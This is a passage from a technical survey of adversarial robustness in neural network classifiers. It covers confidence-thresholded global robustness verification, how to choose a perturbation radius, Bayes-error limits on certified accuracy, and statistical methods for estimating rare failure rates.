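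A three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants commit further crimes, shows the effect of this error. Athavale and colleagues used the same method to test the network's fairness and proved that changing a defendant's recorded ethnicity couldn't alter any answer with confidence above 0.999. They also found an answer with confidence 0.969 that did change. The method couldn't determine whether any answer with confidence between those two values could change.

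### Requiring both answers to be confident

The requirement above is asymmetric, because only one of the two inputs has to reach the threshold. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this can reject sensible networks, and propose a symmetric version that counts a violation only if both inputs reach it:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon, \ \ c(x) > \tau \ \text{ and } \ c(x') > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(x').$$

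They give an example with one input and two classes, A and B. The score of A is the input $x$ and the score of B is always 0, so the class is A for positive inputs and B for negative ones. Confidence falls smoothly to 50 percent at the boundary and exceeds 75 percent only when the input is more than $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ from zero. Two inputs that get different classes with confidence above 75 percent are therefore at least 2.19 apart, so the symmetric requirement holds at a radius of 1.5. The asymmetric requirement fails at that radius because the input 1.1 gets class A with just over 75 percent confidence, while −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, gets class B with 60 percent. To satisfy the asymmetric requirement, this classifier would need a threshold of about 82 percent.

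If the system refuses every answer below 75 percent, the violation is harmless when a disturbance moves the input from 1.1 to −0.4, because the only consequence is a refusal. But if the real input is −0.4 and an attacker changes it to 1.1, the system accepts the answer A for an input it would otherwise have refused, and for which B was the more likely class. Only the asymmetric requirement forbids this. The symmetric version therefore suits systems in which wrongly accepting an ambiguous input does little harm.

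The choice also affects how many inputs the threshold excludes. In the one-feature classifier, the symmetric requirement at a radius of 0.1 holds with a score-gap threshold of 0.0466, half of what the asymmetric requirement needs. This threshold excludes only the inputs between 0.645 and 0.745. The classifier abstains on the same inputs when it uses half the radius, so the symmetric requirement and Leino and colleagues' definition are equivalent for this classifier.

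### How TwoSafe checks pairs of inputs

TwoSafe, the tool that accompanies the 2026 paper, handles whole sets of input pairs at once. It describes each set as a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. For one feature between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, it writes the two inputs as

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,$$

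where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie between −1 and 1. Changing $a$ moves both inputs together, while $b$ and $c$ can separate them by at most 0.1. This covers every allowed pair and no others.

TwoSafe then passes the set through the network layer by layer and keeps a separate record of the difference between the two inputs. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding the results are exact. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative needs an approximation, which makes the set larger than the true one. Without the separate record, the approximations for the two inputs would add up and greatly exaggerate how far the outputs can differ. At the output, TwoSafe checks whether two different classes could both have high enough confidence to violate the requirement. If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the set into smaller ones and tries again. Its proofs are reliable despite the approximations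 because the sets always include every real pair.

Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, with limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The table gives the lowest thresholds that TwoSafe proved.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Radius | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification (LHC) | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
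| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition (HAR) | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition (HAR) | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

In most failures below these thresholds, TwoSafe ran out of time or memory, so they don't show that the networks violate the requirement. On LHC, it ran out of time at 0.6 and 0.7 for both versions. On ACAS Xu, it proved the symmetric version at 0.6, but this took 6,914 of the 7,200 seconds allowed and nearly 169,000 splits of the set. The one definite failure was on HAR at a radius of 0.01, where TwoSafe found a pair that violates the symmetric requirement at 0.6. The same pair violates the asymmetric one, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when it checked that version directly.

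The radii are very small. HAR has 561 inputs that range from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.01 is one two-hundredth of the range. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about one thirty-second of the range of a colour value.

### When the guarantee covers little

Thresholds rely on confidence being low near the decision boundary. Confidence must be low at the boundary itself, where two classes have equal scores, but it can rise steeply on either side. Multiplying the scores in the A and B example by 10 leaves every answer the same, but raises the confidence to 75 percent at the inputs 0.11 and −0.11, which get opposite answers. At a radius of 1.5, the lowest threshold that satisfies the symmetric requirement rises from about 0.68 to 0.9994. Two networks that always give the same answers can therefore get very different results under a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

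Dividing the scores instead makes the requirement easier to meet. If the scores are small enough, no input reaches the threshold, so there is nothing to check and the requirement holds. Athavale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that low-confidence networks can pass this way. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that other research deals with making confidence match accuracy.

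Their own results show why this needs checking. They report that a network for judging credit risk is robust "for all input distances" once confidence reaches 0.75. At a large enough distance, the requirement compares every applicant with every other. If one applicant had confidence above 0.75, all the others would have to get the same class. But the tool found applicants with different classes when it used lower thresholds. So if the claim is literally true, no input has confidence above 0.75 and the guarantee covers nobody. The experiments tested distances only up to 1.0, so the claim may be too broad.

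TwoSafe includes a light check for this problem. It found inputs that reached the required confidence in every network except ACAS Xu, so the proofs for ACAS Xu may hold only because no input reaches that confidence. Those proofs also cover only a small region of the network's inputs. For example, one input variable ranges from 0.6 to 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the other networks, finding one confident input doesn't rule out a trivial proof of the symmetric requirement, which also holds if only one class ever reaches the threshold.

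Some inputs can reach the confidence threshold even when few or no real images do. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared their bounds on the threshold with the confidence of real images. For an MNIST network with 100 neurons and an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the average threshold was about 80 percent of the highest confidence the network could reach on any input. The most confident images in the dataset reached only 73 percent on average, so the guarantee covered few of them, if any. Across all their tests, the upper bound on the threshold averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence of any image in the dataset, or 0.69 times without rotations and shifts. The threshold was much lower for some perturbations. When the perturbation blackened a small square in the corner of the image, the threshold for their largest MNIST network was 2 percent of the maximum, while the most confident images reached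 42 percent.

### How large the verified networks are

The 2026 paper describes TwoSafe as a large advance in scale, from networks with 15 ReLU neurons to networks with 500. The figure of 15 refers only to the 2024 method, and the 2024 work also mentions networks with up to 50 neurons. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons, although it measures confidence by the score gap and works on one class at a time.

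All of these networks are tiny compared with modern image classifiers, but their size is less unusual for small devices. The LHC network is meant for fast hardware at a particle detector, and the HAR network is meant for wearable sensors. Global verification may therefore already be practical for some narrow applications, if the radius is small and the threshold doesn't exclude too many inputs.

Abstention based on Lipschitz bounds works on much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies ImageNet networks with about a billion parameters this way, and reports improvements over earlier work of 8 percent at a straight-line radius of 1 and 3 percent at 36/255. Certification is practical at this size because the developers build the bound into the network, so certifying an answer takes little more than comparing the network's scores. VHAGaR and TwoSafe instead try to prove a property of a network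 after training, which requires searching over pairs of inputs.

A requirement that leaves out inputs near the boundary also needs a limit on how many inputs it may leave out. Otherwise a classifier can pass by refusing everything. A provider might promise that no two accepted inputs within the radius get different classes, and that the classifier refuses at most 10 percent of inputs. The first promise can hold for every possible input, but whether the second holds depends on which inputs arrive. If the one-feature classifier abstains within half the radius of the boundary, it refuses 10 percent of inputs when they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 50 percent when they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8.

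## Choosing how large a perturbation the classifier must withstand

All the requirements so far take the perturbation radius as given, but someone has to choose it. A radius is reasonable at an input only if the correct label stays the same everywhere within it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the limit as the size of the smallest change that turns the input into a member of another class:

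$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\, \|r\| : x + r \text{ correctly belongs to a different class from } x \,\}.$$

If a classifier labels $x$ correctly and keeps that label under every change of this size, it must mislabel the changed input.

In the one-feature example, the closest training points from different classes, 0.4 and 0.7, are 0.3 apart. A classifier that switched halfway between them, at 0.55, would give every training point a margin of at least 0.15. The learned classifier gives the point 0.7 a margin of only 0.0054, so the small margin comes from the training method, not the data.

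The training data don't show that 0.15 is a reasonable radius, though. If the correct label changes at 0.65, the classifier should be required to withstand changes of at most 0.05 at the point 0.7. A classifier that withstood changes of 0.15 there would mislabel the inputs between 0.55 and 0.65.

### How far apart the examples are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between examples of different classes in four image collections. These include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. They used the $l_\infty$ distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

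| Collection | Closest training images of different classes | Half that distance | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Two neighbourhoods can't overlap if the radius is less than half the distance between their centres. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest training distance is about 27/255, while the usual radius is 8/255. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few images that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy.

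Yang and colleagues also prove that enough separation makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose any two members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A member moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so it keeps the correct label. Applied to the five training points of the one-feature example, this rule switches classes at 0.55.

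This result answers the claim in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) that accuracy and robustness may inherently conflict. In that paper's example, one feature equals the label except for occasional errors. The other features are each only weakly informative, averaging $r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other. An accurate classifier combines all the features. But an attacker who can move every feature by $2r$ can make the weak ones indicate the wrong class, so a robust classifier has to rely on the first feature and accept its errors. Yang and colleagues reply that this conflict requires a radius as large as the distance between the class averages, whereas the usual radii for images are much smaller than the distances they measured.

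They blame current training methods instead. One of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified about 91 percent of training images under attack but only 49 percent of test images. The network had become robust around the training images, but that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2023) objects that classifiers that are robust in separate regions can't always be joined into one continuous function, which is what a neural network computes. The objection doesn't affect the proof by Yang and colleagues, because the distance to a class already changes continuously over the whole input space.

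A more serious gap is that the proof needs the distance between all possible members of two classes, while the table gives only distances between images in a collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that very similar images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and they expect high robust accuracy on those sets to be possible. Their argument is reasonable for the test images themselves, but it doesn't show that the correct label stays the same throughout each image's neighbourhood.

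### Small changes that alter the correct label

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For a given handwritten digit, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts to improve the match. They then altered the original to resemble that image as closely as the radius allowed and asked people what they saw. A change counted as successful only if more than 70 percent agreed on a new label.

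At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21 percent of the digits altered by the automatic method and 26 percent of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 percent. None of the unaltered digits got a new label.

These radii are larger than the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues list for MNIST, but other researchers had certified networks at such sizes. For one network, they proved that 87 percent of test images kept their correct label under every change up to 0.4. Within that radius, its labels matched people's for only 60 percent of the automatically altered digits and 12 percent of the manually altered ones. The proof was sound, but the radius was so large that the network provably kept the same label under changes that turned one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues also report that networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 made this kind of mistake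 more often than ordinary networks.

A different distance measure might avoid the problem, but a good one is hard to find. On a photograph of a goldfinch, a change of 19 in straight-line (Euclidean) distance can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird in the picture. A good measure would treat the pineapple as the larger change. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always puts members of the same class closer together than members of different classes is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone with such a measure could label every input by its nearest example without error.

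The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 74 percent of test images correctly under a standard set of attacks at this radius. They then showed people some of the attacked images that fooled it, including one of a horse that people no longer recognised. From this small study, they estimate that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

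Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90 percent robust accuracy, close to their estimate for people. Reaching that level with the methods they studied would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the estimate for people comes from a small group, and the estimate for networks comes from extending the curve far beyond any network yet trained.

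The 10 percent also depends on the attack, which was designed to fool a network and changed what people saw only as a side effect. Someone who set out to change the correct label might succeed on more images within the same radius, just as the manual changes to MNIST digits succeeded more often than the automatic ones. Either way, a network could score 100 percent at 8/255 only by keeping some labels that people reject.

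### Inputs without a single correct label

The limit is even stricter if an unaltered image could belong to more than one class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. It also cites a relabelling of CIFAR-10 by people that left more than a third of the images without a single fixed label.

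The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on such inputs. Even the best classifier can only choose the most probable class $k$ for each input, so its error rate is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_k \Pr(y = k \mid x)\,\big].$$

If 30 percent of the photographs showing such an animal from that angle were of dogs, a classifier that answered "cat" would be wrong on that 30 percent.

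Zhang and Sun use this idea to calculate a ceiling on certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a classifier is correct and provably keeps its answer within the radius. They first blur the classes by spreading each input's label evenly over its neighbourhood. Labels conflict where neighbourhoods of different classes overlap, so blurring can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it. They then count an input as a failure if it is too close to the boundary between the blurred classes, or if it is further away but its blurred label is still uncertain.

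The first test of the method used Moons, a synthetic dataset with two features and known class probabilities. With an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 percent. The calculated ceiling was 85.72 percent, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24 percent.

Nobody knows the class probabilities for CIFAR-10, so Zhang and Sun estimated them by spreading a small amount of probability around each sample image and adding up the results. At a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius, they calculated an upper limit on certified accuracy of 67.49 percent. The highest certified accuracy they knew of was 62.84 percent, from 2023.

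The formula can give too low a ceiling, because it blurs the classes by the radius and then rules out a further strip around the blurred boundary. Suppose the one-feature classifier receives only the inputs 0.4 and 0.7, equally often, and the radius is 0.14. A classifier that switches at 0.55 is correct everywhere within the radius of either input, so its robust accuracy is 100 percent. Zhang and Sun's calculation spreads the classes over the ranges 0.26 to 0.54 and 0.56 to 0.84. It then rules out everything between 0.42 and 0.68, which contains 43 percent of the blurred inputs, so the ceiling is 57 percent.

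The figure of 67.49 percent is therefore not a reliable limit, and the difficulty of estimating probabilities over 3,072 colour values makes it less reliable still. Bartoldson and colleagues report a higher figure, 74 percent, at four times the radius. This doesn't disprove the limit, because they tested with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, and didn't prove robustness. Still, where the correct label is uncertain, no classifier can always be right, and demanding robustness can't reduce that error.

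According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the Bayes error limits accuracy less under a probabilistic requirement, which concerns random perturbations, than under a worst-case one. The limit is similar to that of a worst-case requirement with a much smaller radius.

### How distant examples can lie near a boundary

The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in $l_\infty$ distance, so neighbourhoods of radius 0.3 around them can't overlap. Yet people gave new labels to about a quarter of the digits changed by that amount, because a changed digit can look like another digit without matching any image in the collection. The $l_\infty$ distance counts only the largest difference at any pixel. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so two different digits usually differ by nearly the full range at some pixel. But people can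 read a digit in which one stroke is a faint grey, and adding such a stroke takes a much smaller change.

The gap between examples is even less informative when inputs have many features. Suppose each input has 3,072 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correct label depends only on whether the first feature is positive. Half of all inputs then lie within 0.67 of the true class boundary, but two random inputs are typically about 78 apart in straight-line distance, because small differences in thousands of features add up. Even among 50,000 such inputs, the closest two with different labels would be about 70 apart. Setting the radius to half that distance, 35, would make it about fifty times too large for half of the inputs.

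A related argument concerns the distance to a classifier's nearest error. Suppose inputs follow the same normal distribution and a classifier gets a small share $\mu$ of them wrong. We want to arrange these errors so that as few other inputs as possible lie near them. By a theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the best arrangement is to put all the errors on one side of a flat boundary. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The flat boundary then lies at a distance $a$ from the centre, where $\mu = \Phi(-a)$. Including every input within $\epsilon$ of an error moves the boundary inwards by $\epsilon$, so for any arrangement of the errors,

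$$\Pr\big[\,x \text{ lies within } \epsilon \text{ of an error}\,\big] \ge \Phi(\epsilon - a).$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, $a$ is about 2.33. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 4.65. To withstand changes of size 3 on 99 percent of inputs, the classifier would need an error rate below about 1 in 20 million. The formula doesn't include the number of features, but the typical distance between inputs grows with the square root of that number, so errors get closer relative to this distance as features are added.

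This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. For normal distributions of this kind, the bound becomes $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma - a)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the most variable direction. If $\sigma$ is 10, the distance within which half of the inputs must have an error rises from 2.33 to 23.3. The argument also sets no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier can exist if there is an empty gap between the classes.

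Testing the argument on real photographs would mean finding the arrangement of errors with the fewest inputs nearby. A search could prove that the distribution of photographs doesn't force errors to be close, by finding an arrangement that leaves most photographs far from any error. If the search fails, though, a better arrangement might still exist. The distances measured by Yang and colleagues don't answer the question either, since inputs from the normal distribution are also far apart. The argument from dimension therefore explains how small safe radii could arise, but not how small they are for photographs. The studies with people give more direct evidence, although they cover few images.

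### One radius for every input

A radius that suits most inputs will still be too large for some and may be needlessly small for others. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues point out in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (2020) that inputs beside the boundary can withstand only tiny changes, while inputs in the middle of a class can withstand larger ones.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, show how too large a radius can harm accuracy. Their proof uses two equally likely inputs from different classes that are closer together than the radius, such as 0.4 and 0.7 with a radius of 0.35. Any classifier that labels both correctly changes its label within the radius of each, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always returns the same class has a robust accuracy of 50 percent, the best possible. Training for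 robustness at this radius would therefore favour a classifier that is wrong half the time over one that is always right.

One way to choose a single radius more safely is to measure how many inputs lie close to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier. If at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs lie within the radius of that boundary, the most accurate classifier has a robust error within $\alpha$ of the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier has an ordinary error within $\alpha$ of the lowest possible. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label changes at 0.55, the share is twice the radius. With a radius of 0.1, each of these errors is therefore at most 20 percentage points above the lowest possible, and with a radius of 0.005, at most 1 point.

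A radius chosen this way may still be too small for some inputs. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points, each with two features. On the left, (−1, 0.9) belongs to class 0 and (−1, 1.1) to class 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) belongs to class 0 and (1, 2) to class 1. The left points are only 0.2 apart, so no classifier can meet the requirement at both with a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 meets it at all four points with a radius of 0.1, but this boundary is only 0.1 above the lower right point, even though the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away.

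A boundary that stayed at height 1 on the left and stepped up to 1.45 midway between the two pairs would give each right-hand point a margin of 0.55. Under the fixed requirement, the two boundaries count as equally good, even though the stepped one is safer on the right.

Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose a radius that varies from input to input. Ideally, a classifier should keep its answer under a perturbation whenever the most accurate possible classifier would. That classifier is unknown, so they approximate the radius from labelled data. For each example, they find the nearest example with a different label and require the classifier to keep the correct label up to a fixed fraction $c$ of that distance. If $c$ is at most one half, the neighbourhoods of examples with different labels never overlap.

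With $c = 1/2$, the left-hand points in their example get a radius of 0.1 and the right-hand points get 0.55, so the stepped boundary passes and the horizontal one fails at (1, 0.9). In the one-feature example, the training points 0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 get radii of 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3, respectively. The learned classifier fails only at 0.7, and a classifier that switches at 0.55 passes at all five points.

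Varying radii also have problems. They still depend on distances between examples, so they would also be far too large in the case with 3,072 normally distributed features. One wrongly labelled duplicate, like the one in SVHN, reduces the radius to zero. Collecting more data can only bring the nearest example of another class closer, so the requirement for the same classifier may become easier as the data grows. An input that arrives after deployment has no known label, so there is no way to find the nearest example with a different label.

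Checking the requirement is also difficult. Chowdhury and Urner suggest testing random points within each neighbourhood, which can easily miss a rare adversarial example. They also suggest adding these random points to the training data, and prove that this doesn't spoil the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of its nearest training example. The proof assumes that every input has one certain label, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. They only conjecture that the result extends to other methods.

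Another option is to set no radius and report the average distance at which the classifier's answer changes. Giraudon and colleagues warn that this average depends on the choice of test inputs and can favour the wrong classifier. In the one-feature example, the average margin over the five training points is 0.339 for the learned classifier and 0.31 for one that switches at 0.55. The learned classifier has the better average despite its tiny margin at 0.7, because three of the five points lie far away on the other side of its threshold.

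Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each margin by a measure of how confidently the classifier labels that input correctly, so that easy inputs no longer dominate. For a two-class classifier like the one in the example, the result is the same for every correctly classified input. But it depends only on how steeply the score rises, not on where the boundary lies. Doubling all the scores would halve the result without changing any classifications.

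## Measuring robustness on a sample of inputs

Once developers have chosen a radius, they usually check the classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. The results cover only those inputs. To say anything about inputs nobody has tested, one has to assume that the test inputs and the future ones come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the $n$ test inputs are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, the share of them that pass estimates a probability:

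$$\frac{\text{number of test inputs where } f \text{ is locally robust}}{n} \ \approx\ \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, f \text{ is locally robust at } x \,\big].$$

A robustness score on a test set supports only a probabilistic claim about unseen inputs, even if the check at each test input covers every perturbation within a given radius.

The one-feature classifier, which switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946, has three different robustness figures at a radius of 0.05, depending on the measure. It is locally robust at 4 of its 5 training points, or 80 percent, because only the point at 0.7 is within 0.05 of the switch. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is locally robust at 90 percent of them, since the inputs that fail lie in a band 0.1 wide. If a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 is added to each of these inputs, the predicted class stays the same 97.5 percent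 of the time.

The first two figures differ because they describe different inputs. The five training points are not a uniform random sample of the range. Five would be far too few even if they were, because 4 passes out of 5 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28 to 99.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The second figure counts every input in the band as a failure, but a random disturbance changes the answer there only a quarter of the time on average, so the overall rate of changed answers is a quarter of 10 percent, or 2.5 percent.

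### The worst perturbation for each input

Measuring robust accuracy requires checking, for each test image, whether any perturbation within the radius produces a wrong label. An attack searches for such a perturbation. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how each colour value affects the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. It moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the radius, and repeats this perhaps 10 or 20 times. If the label becomes wrong, the classifier isn't robust on that image. But a better attack might change labels that this one left correct, so the share of images still labelled correctly is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

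That limit can be very loose. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained in 13 ways. One method, CVaR, draws 20 random perturbations of each training image and concentrates on the most harmful. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way still classified 42 percent of test images correctly under 10 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. The figure fell to 33 percent with 20 steps, and to zero under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

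To make results comparable, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The 74 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 is an upper limit on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.9 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for stronger attacks, or for researchers having used the same images for years to decide which methods to keep.

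A verifier gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. For each image, it proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the label, finds one that does, or runs out of time. The lower limit is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Suppose a network mislabels 20 of 100 unperturbed images, an attack makes it mislabel 30 more, and a verifier proves 35 of the remaining 50 robust but runs out of time on the other 15. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 35 and 50 percent, depending on how many of those 15 are robust.

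The gap is much wider for the best-known networks. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) could prove that their network classifies about 35 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and robustly at 8/255, less than half the share that Bartoldson and colleagues measured with attacks on a different network. Verifiers get tight results mainly on networks trained to be easy to verify, and this training lowers accuracy considerably.

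Verifiers that check one image at a time can handle larger networks than those that check all pairs of inputs, such as VHAGaR and TwoSafe. α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters. The competition has also included VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, although some of the VGG-16 test cases let only a few pixels change. What a tool can prove depends at least as much on the radius and the way the network was trained as on the number of parameters.

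### How many tests a low failure rate needs

A requirement about random perturbations looks much easier to check than a worst-case requirement. The tester draws an input, perturbs it at random, and sees whether the classifier's answer is right. The tester doesn't have to search for the worst perturbation, and can test a network of any size without access to its inner workings.

The difficulty is the number of tests. If a classifier fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough failure-free tests to make that probability at most 5 percent:

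$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a failure rate below 0.1 percent, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,700. For a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent, and perturbing the same image many times doesn't achieve that. Suppose a classifier always fails on 5 percent of images and never fails on the rest. A tester who perturbs each of 30 images 100 times has run 3,000 tests. There is still a 21 percent chance that the classifier fails on none of the 30 images. All 3,000 tests would then succeed and seem to support a failure rate below 0.1 percent, even though the true rate is 5 percent. Each of the 2,995 tests therefore needs its own input as well as its own perturbation.

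Published figures rest on fairly few perturbations per image; PRBench draws 100. Over thousands of images, this gives a good estimate of the average failure rate, but the estimate for any single image is much less precise. If the classifier labels all 100 perturbed copies of an image correctly, one can conclude only that the image's failure rate is probably below 3 percent. This affects one of PRBench's measures, the share of images whose failure rate is at most 1 percent. An image counts toward that share if the classifier mislabels at most one of its 100 copies, so an image with a true failure rate of 2 percent would be counted about 40 percent of the time.

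### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid waiting for a rare failure by approaching it in stages. They define a margin for each disturbed input $x$,

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne y}\,\big[\, z_i(x) - z_y(x) \,\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. The classifier fails when $s(x)$ reaches 0. Their method, multi-level splitting, first draws random disturbances and keeps those with the highest margins. It then draws new ones from the region around the survivors, keeps the best of those, and continues until many of the draws are failures. Multiplying the shares that survived each stage gives the failure probability.

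In the one-feature example, a random disturbance with a radius of 0.05 moves the input 0.7445 to somewhere between 0.6945 and 0.7945. The answer changes only below 0.69459459, which happens about once in 1,057 tries. In the first stage, the tenth of the draws nearest to failure lie below 0.7045. A tenth of new draws from that part of the range lie below 0.6955, and a tenth of new draws from below 0.6955 lie below 0.6946. Between 0.6945 and 0.6946, 94.6 percent of draws change the answer. Multiplying these fractions gives the correct probability, $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.946 = 0.000946$. For a failure rate of one in a billion, nine such stages could replace roughly 3 billion ordinary tests.

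Drawing new values from a chosen part of the range is easy with one feature, but with 3,072 features the method has to make many small random moves from the survivors and reject those that lower the margin too far. If the failures lie in a separate pocket, away from the early survivors, the moves may never reach it, and the estimate will then be too low. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) developed a faster version for testers who have access to the network's gradients.

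Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also treat the input as random. They draw two inputs from the input distribution and estimate the probability that the outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, given that the inputs are close. Their algorithm first calculates a region that is certain to contain every violation, though it may also contain harmless pairs. It then samples mostly inside that region and corrects the estimate for this bias. If the region has a probability of 0.001 and 1 percent of the pairs in it are violations, the overall violation rate is 0.00001. Sampling from the whole distribution would use about 999 of every 1,000 tests on pairs that were sure to pass.

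This definition suits inputs with few features better than photographs. Even the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius apart. Two independently drawn photographs would almost never be close enough to count, so the tester would need a mathematical model of the input distribution. The result would then depend on that model.

A third method, *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), perturbs one input many times and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class each time. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, applies a mathematical transformation that often makes them do so. From the fitted distribution, it calculates how often a wrong class would exceed a chosen confidence, even if none did in the sample. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on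 large networks whose parameters are secret. Levy and Katz also found that robustness can vary considerably between the classes of a single network, which an average over all classes conceals.

But the curve has to be accurate in a region with no data. For a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million event lies about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of 1,000 draws will rarely contain a value beyond 4 standard deviations. A statistical test can confirm only that the middle of the sample looks normal. If the distant tail is slightly fatter than the curve, the real failure rate may be many times the estimate.

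Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method to a whole class of inputs in *gRoMA*, which applies RoMA to a sample of inputs from the class, averages the results, and bounds the error of that average with Hoeffding's inequality. The margin of error is wide because the inequality holds for any bounded quantity. For values between 0 and 1, a sample of 100 inputs gives a margin of about 14 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A margin of 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million inputs.

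### Why random perturbations rarely reach the boundary

In the one-feature example, the failure rate is 10 percent when an attacker chooses the disturbance and 2.5 percent when it is random. The difference gets much larger as the number of features grows.

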